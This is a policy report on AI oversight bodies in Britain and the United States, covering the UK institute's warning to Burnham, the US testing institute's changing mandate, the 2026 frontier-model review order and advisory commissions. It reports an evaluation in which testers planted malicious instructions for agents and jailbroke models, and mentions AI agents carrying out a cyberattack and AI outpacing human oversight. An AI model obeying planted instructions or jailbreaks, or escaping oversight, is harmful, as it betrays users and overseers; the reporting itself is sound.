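De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They thought it highly uncertain how far this would go, but said it might lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement. They also warned that AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", again stressing their uncertainty. They told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and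 that there is no reliable proof these methods will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

This is a serious warning from people who have seen more unreleased models than almost anyone else in government. It also points to a limit in their access. If AI speeds up AI development, much of the change will happen inside companies before there is a finished model to share. Testers who see a model a few weeks before launch would learn what it can do, but perhaps not how little human work went into making it.

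The passages Burnham read out contain no request for a law, a budget or a power, and his office described the letter as a briefing on growing risks. By the test of usable advice, they were timely and credible but did not specify who should do what. This left Burnham free to choose the remedy, though that may be the right division of labour for an institute that supplies evidence.

The letter probably supported his statement more than it caused it. In September he had promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. On Saturday 28 November, the day before the letter arrived, he had discussed the risks with Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. He told MPs that his intervention came from those conversations, from talks with other leaders and from the institute. The Department for Work and Pensions had also just suffered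 a cyberattack that he thought AI had assisted. He said organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

The institute may still have had more influence than the date of the letter suggests, because its staff had been talking to Burnham in the preceding days. It also gave him a public statement from his own experts that he could quote, which must have made it easier to say something alarming about an industry his government wants to attract.

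### What Burnham promised

Burnham told the committee it was time to draw "a line in the sand", and he set out four principles. People must keep control of AI and be able to intervene when it goes wrong. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts, possibly working inside the companies, must be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve good purposes and be kept from people who would misuse it.

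Byrne said that these principles echoed his committee's report, and they do on verification and incident reporting. But Burnham did not propose a British power to obtain a model or halt its release. His first principle also does not specify whether a user, the developer or a government would intervene.

Ministers can quickly change what they say, but policy changes when someone gets a new duty, power or budget. The commitments in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) look different when sorted by whether they change policy in this sense or only what ministers say.

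| Commitment | New on 30 November? | Effect on developers |
|---|---|---|
| An international agreement, the "Manchester Compact" | The name, perhaps; Burnham announced the G20 plan in September | None until countries agree and put it into force |
| International standards from the institute | Yes | None yet; the institute will publish details for discussion |
| A cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham | Yes | None directly |
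| A request that companies be transparent, with an offer of independent evaluation | Yes | Companies can decline |
| £500 million for AI testing, cyber defences and protection of public services | No; it was in the Budget | None |
| The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | No; already before Parliament | Depends on its final clauses |

The cabinet committee could be the most important of the new commitments because it gives ministers a place to consider the institute's warnings. Burnham will chair it himself, so departments that disagree about regulation will have to argue in front of him. The money could also matter a great deal to an institute with a frozen budget, but No 10 gave no separate figure for it. The institute has also gained a larger diplomatic role, because Burnham offered its expertise to other countries, but none of the commitments gives it a right to access models.

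In his BBC interview on 6 December, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds cited the risk of losing access to new models as a reason to reject a law requiring independent tests of them, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). This does not strictly contradict Burnham's position, since a government can support independent checks as an international principle and still refuse to impose them alone. But if other countries do not agree to the principle, Burnham's third guardrail remains voluntary.

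Reynolds's position is harder to reconcile with the inspection and testing clause that the government tabled for the cyber bill in October. No 10 did not mention the clause when it summarised the bill on 30 November. Ministers may see the clause as a reserve power for emergencies rather than the general testing law that Reynolds rejected. If Parliament passes it in that form, the government will have what Starmer's ministers promised but never delivered, a legal route to models. It will then have to decide whether to use that power the next time Washington asks a company to wait.

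## The United States: the institute at NIST and its changes of mandate

The US AI Safety Institute has had three names in three years, and the first change removed the word "safety". Throughout, it has stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, with a budget of about $10 million a year. In June 2026 the US government began to control who could use the newest frontier models, a decision that a testing institute ought to inform. The same month, officials told the institute to stop publishing its reviews of models.

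### An institute built on an executive order

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe and trustworthy AI, on 30 October 2023. Through an executive order, a president can direct how federal agencies use the powers and money Congress has given them, but cannot add to either. A later president can revoke the order without Congress's approval.

Biden's order used a 1950 law about defence production to require developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety tests to the government. It also gave NIST tasks such as writing guidelines for testing models. Two days later, during the Bletchley Park summit, the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, separately announced an institute to carry out NIST's share of the work.

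The institute got its purpose from the order and nearly everything else from NIST. Its staff were employees of NIST, which has its own act of Congress and is more than a century old. NIST was also a sensible host because it writes standards without enforcing them and companies are used to working with it. But it had little money to spare, and in 2024 the institute had only about a dozen staff.

Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser who had worked on the order, became the first director in February 2024. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, joined as head of AI safety. The institute set up a consortium of companies, universities and civil society groups, which grew to more than 280 members, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*.

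### Revocation and renaming

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, ending the testing and reporting requirements on developers. Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* interprets this as a sign that the administration wanted lighter regulation. The institute survived because its staff still worked for NIST and its agreements with developers did not depend on the order. But it no longer had a presidential instruction to do the work the department had created it to do.

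Kelly left in February. The administration left the institute out of that month's international AI summit in Paris, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). Press reports said dismissals were coming among NIST's newest employees, which was especially worrying for the institute because almost everyone there was new.

In late May, Axios reported a name for the institute that would have kept the word "safety". An early draft of the press release gave the institute largely the same responsibilities as before. Days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called the new centre "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". The institute's tasks changed as follows.

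| Subject | Safety Institute, 2023–24 | CAISI, from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Evaluate emerging risks from AI and address its known harms | Lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable" risks to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons |
| Standards | Guidelines on safety, security and testing, and on identifying AI-generated content | Guidelines on security, and help for industry in writing voluntary standards |
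| Companies | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements, and a role as industry's main contact in government |
| Foreign models | No separate task | Compare American and adversary systems, and look for backdoors and foreign influence |
| Other countries | Build a network of institutes with shared methods | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad |

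MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presented the change as the same core mission under a new name. This is roughly right for testing, because the institute had already concentrated on cyber, biological and chemical risks and it kept its voluntary agreements. NIST (2025) told its advisers that the centre would stay inside the agency.

The changes to the rest of the mandate were larger. A body that represents American companies against foreign regulation has a reason to avoid findings that foreign regulators could use. The word "demonstrable" also matters because the most serious risks from future models, such as a loss of human control, are hard to demonstrate in advance. An evaluator who wanted to study these risks would have to argue that they belonged under national security.

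In September 2026, Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* reported. The institute, then called CAISI, therefore got its third name, the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its published tasks are almost word for word the same as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". One of the few other differences is that the 2025 text, which SSTI reproduced, named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory as a partner on voluntary standards, while the current text mentions only NIST staff.

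### Four changes at the top and the same $10 million

Collin Burns became the institute's director in April 2026 and held the post for less than a week. The government fired him, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (PYMNTS, *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*, 2026), and nobody gave a reason (24matins, *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s’en va*, 2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became the institute's acting head as well (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026), and he still held both jobs in November.

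The UK institute has also changed directors often, but it is much larger. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the US institute 17 tasks. By April 2026 it had six technical teams, covering subjects such as agent security, cyber, and chemical and biological risks, according to Longterm Wiki's *US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI)*.

Its budget did not grow to match. In November 2026, ABC News reported a budget of $10 million a year, the same as in 2024 and about an eighth of what Britain spends. That is only about twice the budget of Australia's institute, although the United States hosts most of the leading developers. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the institute more money, which is unusual for a company whose products the institute tests. A well-funded federal tester would probably suit OpenAI better than dozens of state regulators, but that does not make the request wrong.

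### What the institute tested, and who used the results

In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Like the British arrangements, these were voluntary. The US and UK institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Anthropic could act on the findings before launch, but the institutes did not publish them until November 2024, about four weeks after the public had started using the model.

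The institute's best-known publication under Trump is *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, from September 2025. The AI Action Plan had asked for evaluations of Chinese models. Staff compared three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. They used 19 benchmarks, some of them private, and also ran security tests:

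- **Ability.** The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks.
- **Cost.** GPT-5-mini cost 35 per cent less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance on 13 of the benchmarks.
- **Hijacking.** Testers planted malicious instructions in material that an AI agent had to read. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents built on American frontier models to follow them.
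- **Jailbreaking.** With a common technique for getting round safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models.

The hijacking and jailbreaking results are useful to anyone choosing a model, because they measure faults that a buyer would struggle to find alone. The ability comparison is less informative about safety. It also suited the administration, and Lutnick presented the findings as evidence that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. This doesn't make the results wrong, but readers have more reason to want an outside check when the tester's mandate includes promoting American dominance in standards.

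The evaluation was public, so its readers included federal agencies, companies and allied governments. It's hard to trace a decision to the evaluation. Parts of the Commerce Department had told staff about six months earlier not to use DeepSeek on government devices. The evaluation also did not specify who should act on its findings or how.

The institute later agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, evaluate models for USAi, a platform through which agencies can use AI. NIST describes this as evaluation at the procurement stage, which brings the institute closer to an actual decision. A buyer can refuse a model without any new law, so this modest role may give the institute more practical influence than a report for a global audience, but it protects only the government as a customer.

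### The June 2026 order

Trump signed his own order on AI security on 2 June 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos Preview had shown how well a model could attack computer networks. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the text, Executive Order 14409. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review with these steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
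2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence agency, decides, using a classified benchmark of the model's cyber abilities.
3. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure before others get the model.

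The 30-day period comes before the model's release to trusted partners, although many accounts say it comes before public release. If the partners then have exclusive access for a few weeks, the public waits longer than 30 days.

The order does not mention the institute. It puts the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA in charge, and requires them to consult the Commerce Secretary "through" NIST's director. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the rejected May draft left Commerce out of the consultation. That draft also allowed 90 days of access, which some in industry had wanted to cut to 14.

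Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) nonetheless expected the institute to play a meaningful part in the reviews, because so much of the government's technical expertise was there. That is plausible, but the institute's mandate covers unclassified evaluations, and the order makes the decisive test classified. The order's benchmark also measures only cyber abilities, so a model would not be covered for being able to help someone make a biological weapon, which the institute is supposed to test for.

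### Export controls and the end of "voluntary"

The order states that its review section does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models, but the Commerce Department can still stop a model by using export-control law. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the department used that law to make Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Brennan Center (2026) describes Fable 5 as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. According to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at scale, so it had to shut the models down for everyone. They came back on 1 July.

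The legal basis was doubtful. Under American export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner can count as exporting it, even inside the United States. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog called this rule a strained fit for a chatbot, because the outputs a foreign user might obtain do not exist yet, and the government had previously said that potential access does not count as a release. Commerce could have tried to add the models themselves to its control list, but the category that would have covered them was part of a Biden rule that the Trump administration had rescinded in May 2025.

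Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, objected that the letter to Anthropic contained no standards and rested on "contested technical facts and personality conflicts". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that same month that the government should have the power to block dangerous models, but on the basis of third-party assessment and with protection against political favouritism. The Commerce Department already had an institute that could assess models. A published test could have settled some of the disputed facts, or at least shown outsiders what the two sides disagreed about.

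On 26 June, without waiting for a letter, OpenAI confirmed that it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited group that the government had vetted, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). It added that it did not think such a process should become "the long-term default". In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) took this to show that the government was making policy for the whole industry rather than singling out Anthropic.

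In July the administration began deciding which organizations could use the newest models early, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that the administration approved private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report.

"De facto licensing" is a fair description of this, because a developer that has seen a competitor lose its best products overnight will find it hard to decline a voluntary review. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called the framework voluntary "in name only", and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had made much the same argument in June. But an ordinary licensing law would at least contain criteria, deadlines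 and a right of appeal. Just Security pointed out that the order invokes no statute that could support mandatory permits and predicted that the courts would quickly stop an attempt to require them, but a company would have to be willing to sue the government that reviews its next model to get that protection.

### A framework that few people have read

The White House presented the finished framework to AI companies on 4 August and told them it would not be published. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among those at the briefing. The public knows about the framework mostly from people who were there. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities and national security risks, that it excludes open models, and that "state-of-the-art"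 had no clear definition. Techdirt's *Trump’s AI Framework Is So Bad* (2026) recounted that reviewers test a model's cyber abilities and then share the model with federal agencies and selected companies.

Even the companies that attended were working largely from memory a month later, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). The framework contained no process for companies to report publicly on incidents that a model caused before its release. A breach at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had just shown why such reporting mattered. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported fears in the industry that developers who had not attended would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

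Keeping the benchmark secret is reasonable, as it is for any institute's most sensitive tests. There is much less reason to hide the definition of a covered model, the timetable or the rules for choosing partners, because companies need this information to comply. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, still listed as unknown which models the framework covered, who had access to it and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question was urgent because the White House had just interrupted British testers' access.

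The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four federal agencies for details of the reviews, including their legal authority, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*. In early November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration was still refusing to release those details.

### More influence, or less independence?

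In June, officials directed the institute to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the new order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. More recently, the White House asked the institute's officials to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press.

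Some people see an opportunity in this. An institute that answers to the White House may get more prominence and money than one several levels down in the Commerce Department, as ABC News reported. It could also warn officials about a model while they can still stop its release, whereas public reports written for researchers usually come too late.

Critics worry that political appointees could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Their concern doesn't depend on proof that this has happened, because outsiders could not tell if it had. When the institute published its DeepSeek results, other researchers could question the choice of models and repeat some of the tests. If it now tells the White House that a model is safe, outsiders cannot learn how it tested the model, whether officials listened or whether they asked for a different answer.

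Both accounts can be true, because an adviser can be influential even if outsiders can't check its work. But the evidence is much stronger for secrecy than for influence. Officials paused the reports and withheld the framework, while the institute's greater influence is still mostly a prediction. The NSA's director decides which models the review covers, the order requires agencies to consult NIST but not to follow its advice, and the institute's budget hasn't risen. In cybersecurity, where the NSA has deep expertise of its own, the institute may be only one of several advisers.

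The institute has still published some work during the pause. NIST's page for the institute lists its assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. The institute has also published practices for responding to incidents during training and testing, and a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people carry out harmful tasks. The draft is open for comment until February 2027. It seems easier for the institute to publish general methods, or findings about Chinese models, than findings about American models.

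### What a law could protect

Congress came close to establishing the institute in law in 2024. In July the Senate commerce committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have authorised the institute by name. In September the House science committee approved the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, which would have set up a similar centre at NIST. Both bills had bipartisan support, and large AI developers urged Congress to act before the end of the year. Neither bill got a vote in the full House or Senate, and both lapsed when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025, seventeen days before Trump revoked Biden's order.

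The institute still has no such law. In June 2026 members of both parties released a discussion draft of a federal AI framework that would also override some state AI laws for a time, according to Pillsbury. The draft is for comment and has no legal force. Tying the institute to a fight over state laws might delay its law, as Britain's testing bill stalled after ministers combined it with copyright.

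An act that merely established the institute would have protected it less than supporters hoped. Without such an act, the institute has kept its staff, its budget line and its place at NIST, but it has lost a settled mandate, a lasting director and the freedom to publish. To protect those, Congress would have to write the institute's tasks into the act, give the director a fixed term, and require a public version of each evaluation by a deadline, with classified details in a separate annex for congressional committees.

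## The United States: three advisory commissions and committees

Congress has never passed a law for the testing institute at NIST, but it has created two AI advisory bodies by statute. At least 19 recommendations from the first, the National Security Commission on AI, became law in a single defence act. The same act created the second, the National AI Advisory Committee, which had no members until more than three months after its first report was due. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set up a third body, the AI Safety and Security Board, on Biden's orders and without a statute. The Trump administration dismissed the board's members after less than nine months.

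### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 sets the procedure for most groups of outsiders that advise the president or a federal agency. Bull (2011), in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act*, traces it to two worries in Congress: that panels multiplied and wasted money, and that special interests could capture them. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, a guide for members of Congress, describe the main steps:

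1. The agency files a charter that defines the committee's task. The committee cannot meet without one, and the agency has to renew it every two years, which makes it harder for a panel to outlive its purpose.
2. The agency chooses members who are "fairly balanced" in their points of view, so that one interest cannot fill the panel. If the agency set up the committee by its own choice, it must also write a plan for finding suitable candidates.
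3. Ethics officials check the members whom the agency appoints for their own expertise. These members count as temporary government employees, so they disclose their finances and deal with any conflicts of interest. Members who speak for a group, such as a union or an industry, count as "representatives" and skip these checks, because everyone expects them to take a side.
4. The agency announces each meeting at least 15 days ahead and normally opens it to the public. A federal official has to attend.
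5. The committee keeps detailed minutes, and the public can ask for its papers, so outsiders can see what the advice rests on.

The first two steps take most of the time. Bull, who worked for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), an agency that studies how government works, drew on surveys and interviews with officials who run advisory committees. They said that forming a committee took at least several months and sometimes more than a year. Agencies caused most of the delay themselves by balancing members on more factors than the Act requires and by sending each proposal through several levels of approval. The central review of charters added little. One agency usually took eight or nine months to form a committee, about as long as Australia's industry department took to produce its shortlist, but formed one in three weeks when it was a high priority.

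The Act protects openness less than it appears to. According to ACUS's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act* (2011), agencies had closed 71 per cent of that year's committee meetings entirely to the public. Subcommittees can also work in private if they report to a parent committee rather than directly to an official.

It also requires the president to tell Congress, when a presidential advisory committee publishes a report, either what he proposes to do about it or why he will do nothing. Stuessy and Marchsteiner note that other committees have no similar guarantee of a response.

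### From mandate to first advice

| Body | Mandate | First members | First report | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Commission on AI | 13 August 2018 | Late 2018, within five months | July 2019, about seven months later | Closed on 1 October 2021 |
| National AI Advisory Committee | 1 January 2021 | April 2022, after 15 months | May 2023, about 13 months later | Status unclear since January 2025 |
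| AI Safety and Security Board | 30 October 2023 | April 2024, after six months | November 2024, about seven months later | Abolished on 7 March 2025 |

The commission (NSCAI) got its members quickly because Congress had decided who would choose them. According to NSCAI's published list of members, leaders of six congressional committees nominated 12 of the 15, and cabinet secretaries nominated the other three. Each nominator had to find only one or two people, and no agency had to balance a whole panel. The appointments were made in late 2018, according to Simonite's (2021) Wired article, *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security—and Boosted Big Tech*.

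Even so, the commission missed its first deadline. The law gave it six months to report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Defense Authorization Act Creates New Commission* (2018), but its initial report came out eleven months after President Trump signed the law. Its first concrete recommendations followed in March 2020.

The National AI Advisory Committee was slower mainly because the Commerce Department started late. The department did not announce the committee and begin looking for members until September 2021, eight months after the law took effect (Bradbury, *Commerce Department creates an artificial intelligence committee*). It took another seven months to appoint 27 experts (NIST, *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee*). A new administration had taken office three weeks after the law took effect, which explains only part of the delay.

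DHS exempted its board from the Advisory Committee Act and still took six months to name the members. This fits Bull's finding that the Act itself is not the main cause of delay.

### The commission and the defence act

Congress asked the commission how to "advance the development" of AI for national security. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was vice-chair. They chose to publish advice before the final report. NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) came out in March, soon after the president's budget request and while Congress was considering the next year's spending. It included a funding table and an appendix of legislative language that committee staff could copy into a bill. NSCAI's *Final Report*, published a year later, also included draft laws and executive orders.

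The commission itself counted how many of its recommendations Congress enacted. It put the total at over 19 in the defence act for 2021, as ExecutiveGov reported when the commission closed. Its former spokesperson, Tara Rigler, gave the figure as 19 in The Batch's *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021). Neither figure comes with the number of proposals Congress rejected, so neither is a success rate. The Batch also credited Wired with the claim that Congress had written the recommendations into over 190 laws in 2021, which cannot be right because Congress passed fewer than 100 laws that year. Several more recommendations went into the defence act for 2022, according to Lamberth (2021), a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.

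One of the 19 is easy to trace. In March 2020 the commission proposed adding computational thinking to the aptitude test that military recruits take. Computational thinking is roughly the ability to break a problem into steps a computer could carry out. Congress included a provision on it in the defence act, which became law about nine months later, on 1 January 2021, when the Senate completed an override of Trump's veto. The advice was usable because it concerned a specific test run by one department and arrived while a bill was open. The proposal was also cheap, and hardly anyone had a reason to oppose it.

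Like most of the others, that recommendation was not a guardrail. The March 2020 proposals were mainly to give the government more research money, more technical staff and new offices. The ethics proposals covered training agency employees and documenting agency systems, and put no duties on developers. The commission's record shows that Congress will adopt detailed advice on building up AI, which is much easier to win support for than limits on the companies that make it.

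The commission's openness did not obviously help or hurt. It held five public sessions, released more than 2,500 pages and posted drafts for comment. But this was not entirely voluntary. The privacy group EPIC sued, and a federal court ruled in June 2020 that the Advisory Committee Act applied to the commission. By then the commission had published its March recommendations, which it had prepared without public meetings.

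### Draft laws or friends in Congress?

Supporters of the AI commission often attribute its influence to the ready-made legal text it supplied. Comparing it with the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which advised on cyberattacks, allows a limited test of this claim. The same defence act created both commissions in 2018, and both drafted legislation for the 2021 defence act. The main difference is that the cyber commission included sitting members of Congress, among them its two chairs, Senator Angus King and Representative Mike Gallagher.

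The cyber commission got 25 of its 52 legislative recommendations into that act, according to FDD (2020), a think tank that later took in the commission's successor project. The commission also counted 25 (Cyberspace Solarium Commission, 2021). FDD put the usual rate at about 31 per cent for commissions that Congress does not set up after a disaster. The commission's lawmakers had introduced dozens of amendments themselves (FCW, 2020). King later said that the commission had sought 180 approvals from committees and subcommittees in one year (Cybersecurity Dive).

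Legislators on a commission can help, but the AI commission got at least 19 recommendations enacted without any. Instead, the chairs and senior opposition members of the two armed services committees, which write the defence act, had each nominated a commissioner. Mac Thornberry, after whom the act is named, chose Schmidt, Adam Smith chose Eric Horvitz, Jim Inhofe chose Katharina McFarland, and Jack Reed chose Work. These four politicians were likely to read what their nominees sent them.

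The commission also kept working after it delivered its advice. Its executive director, Yll Bajraktari, said the commissioners would focus on getting proposals into the next defence act, according to Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report*. Most expert groups disband after reporting, which leaves nobody to answer a committee's questions or accept a compromise on wording.

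Draft text probably matters less than these connections. It saves congressional staff time and makes them less likely to misunderstand a proposal, but the cyber commission's drafts still needed 180 approvals, and more than half of its legislative recommendations were left out of the 2021 act. FDD (2025) recommends that commissions both draft bills and hire staff with long experience in Congress. A proper test would need a commission with good drafts and no allies, and neither of these commissions fits that description. Both also benefited from a defence bill that Congress passes every year.

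### The National AI Advisory Committee

The National AI Advisory Committee had a harder job because the law asked it to advise on American competitiveness, the state of AI science, the workforce, research funding, legal rights, international cooperation and several other subjects. Its first annual report contained 14 objectives and 24 actions for the White House, according to NAIAC (2024), the committee's own summary of its work. A subcommittee studied how police use AI.

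By January 2025, NAIAC's *National AI Advisory Committee* (2025) listed further advice on testing AI in the field, buying AI for government and collecting data to protect civil rights. One recommendation, to require public summary reporting on the use of high-risk AI, was a guardrail. It is unclear whether any agency adopted it. The president's duty to respond may not have covered this recommendation, because Congress, not the president, created the committee. The committee advised the president, so he could have responded anyway, but no law clearly required him to.

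On 28 January 2025, eight days after Trump's inauguration, the committee approved a draft report for the new administration. The report covered ten areas and five broader priorities, the first of which was competitiveness and innovation, according to Akin Gump's *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025). This was a sensible attempt to stay relevant, since the committee had to advise whoever was president. But the committee had no visible role afterwards, and it is unclear whether it still meets.

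Because the committee was created by statute, a president cannot abolish it by executive order. He can, however, leave it without a current charter, in which case the government treats it as inactive and it can do no business. This is a real possibility, because the Trump administration had terminated or suspended more than 100 federal advisory committees by July 2026, according to NPR's *Trump cuts target federal advisory boards* (2026). In January 2026 a House subcommittee held a hearing to prepare a renewal of the law behind the committee, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026). Congress could use the renewal to set a deadline for appointments and require a reply to each report.

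### The AI Safety and Security Board

DHS wanted its board to advise on the use of AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and airports. DHS's *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024) asked for advice that was "specific, actionable, timely, and strategic", and listed guardrails among the subjects. The secretary of homeland security chaired the board, appointed its members and could remove them at will. The department exempted the board from the Advisory Committee Act because its subject was sensitive, so it did not have to meet in public.

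Thirteen of the board's 22 founding members ran companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia, Alphabet, Delta Air Lines and Northrop Grumman. The others were mostly academics, civil rights leaders and elected officials. Members this senior could make commitments on behalf of their organisations, which most advisers cannot.

The board's main product was a framework, published in November 2024, that divided responsibilities among cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. It was specific about who should act, but entirely voluntary. For example, it encouraged developers to support independent assessments of models that posed a heightened risk to infrastructure. No mandatory requirement followed, and there is no sign that the framework influenced the government's reviews of frontier models in 2026.

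The department dismissed all its advisers when the framework was 67 days old. In a letter of 20 January 2025, which Reuters saw, the acting secretary wrote of "eliminating the misuse of resources". A spokesperson told reporters that the department would not tolerate committees that "push agendas" against the president's, according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. In a letter on the website of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025), a senator accepted that every president may choose his own advisers, but called it "brash and shortsighted" to dismiss the existing ones without replacements ready. A former member of two DHS panels predicted in *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025) that new committees would tell the department what it wanted to hear.

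The AI board never got new members. DHS's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) abolished it and seven other bodies from 7 March. Biden's order, which was the basis for the board, had been revoked on the same day its members were dismissed. Following the Advisory Committee Act would probably not have saved the board, since an agency can close a committee it chose to create. Having chief executives as members did not save it either, though several had access to the new president.

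### Do company members make advice practical, or bias it?

People who want executives on these panels argue that executives know what is feasible. The commission best supports this view. Its members included Andy Jassy of Amazon Web Services and Safra Catz of Oracle, and Martijn Rasser of the Center for a New American Security praised its "very concrete, strategic plan" in Simonite's article. The executives compete for engineers, so they probably helped with the proposals on hiring.

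But the commission's advice was practical in large part because it drew on knowledge of government. It depended on details of military recruitment, federal job classifications and the budget calendar, which former officials and congressional staff understand better than most chief executives. The DHS board had a larger share of company heads and produced much less advice that anyone could enact. This is only weak evidence against including company members, because the board was shorter-lived and had no mandate from Congress, but it suggests that seniority in industry is not what makes advice practical.

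There is also suggestive evidence of bias. Simonite pointed out that commissioners' companies competed for Pentagon contracts, such as the $10 billion JEDI cloud contract, and that Schmidt had invested in a defence contractor. The commission then recommended that the Pentagon draw computing from "a pool of vetted cloud companies" and use commercial AI for administrative work. Both ideas may be good for the Pentagon, which could hardly build everything itself, but they would also bring business to companies represented on the commission. Two commissioners, Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google, abstained on two chapters of the final report because of perceived conflicts of interest, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*.

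Bias would be easier to see in what a panel leaves out. The commission's early recommendations put few burdens on AI companies, and any burdens in the DHS framework were voluntary. Executives protecting their employers could explain this, but so could the panels' mandates. Congress had asked the commission how to speed AI up, and the board could only advise a secretary who may not have had legal authority over developers. A fairer test would be to give the same question to panels with and without company members, which no government has done.

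Disclosure would at least let readers judge the conflicts. ACUS warned in 2011 that agencies were misusing the "representative" label by applying it to people chosen for their expertise, and recommended reserving it for members who speak for a group with a stake in the outcome. DHS's founding notice made every member of the AI board a representative, so the chief executives and professors on it didn't have to go through the ethics checks for government employees.

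## California's working group on frontier models: from report to law

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill on 29 September 2024 and named three scholars the same day to advise California on guardrails. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which follows much of their advice, but legislators removed most of what the scholars wanted on independent checks. In the summer after the law took effect, state officials concluded that its reporting rules did not cover a cyberattack by OpenAI's agents.

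### The veto of SB 1047

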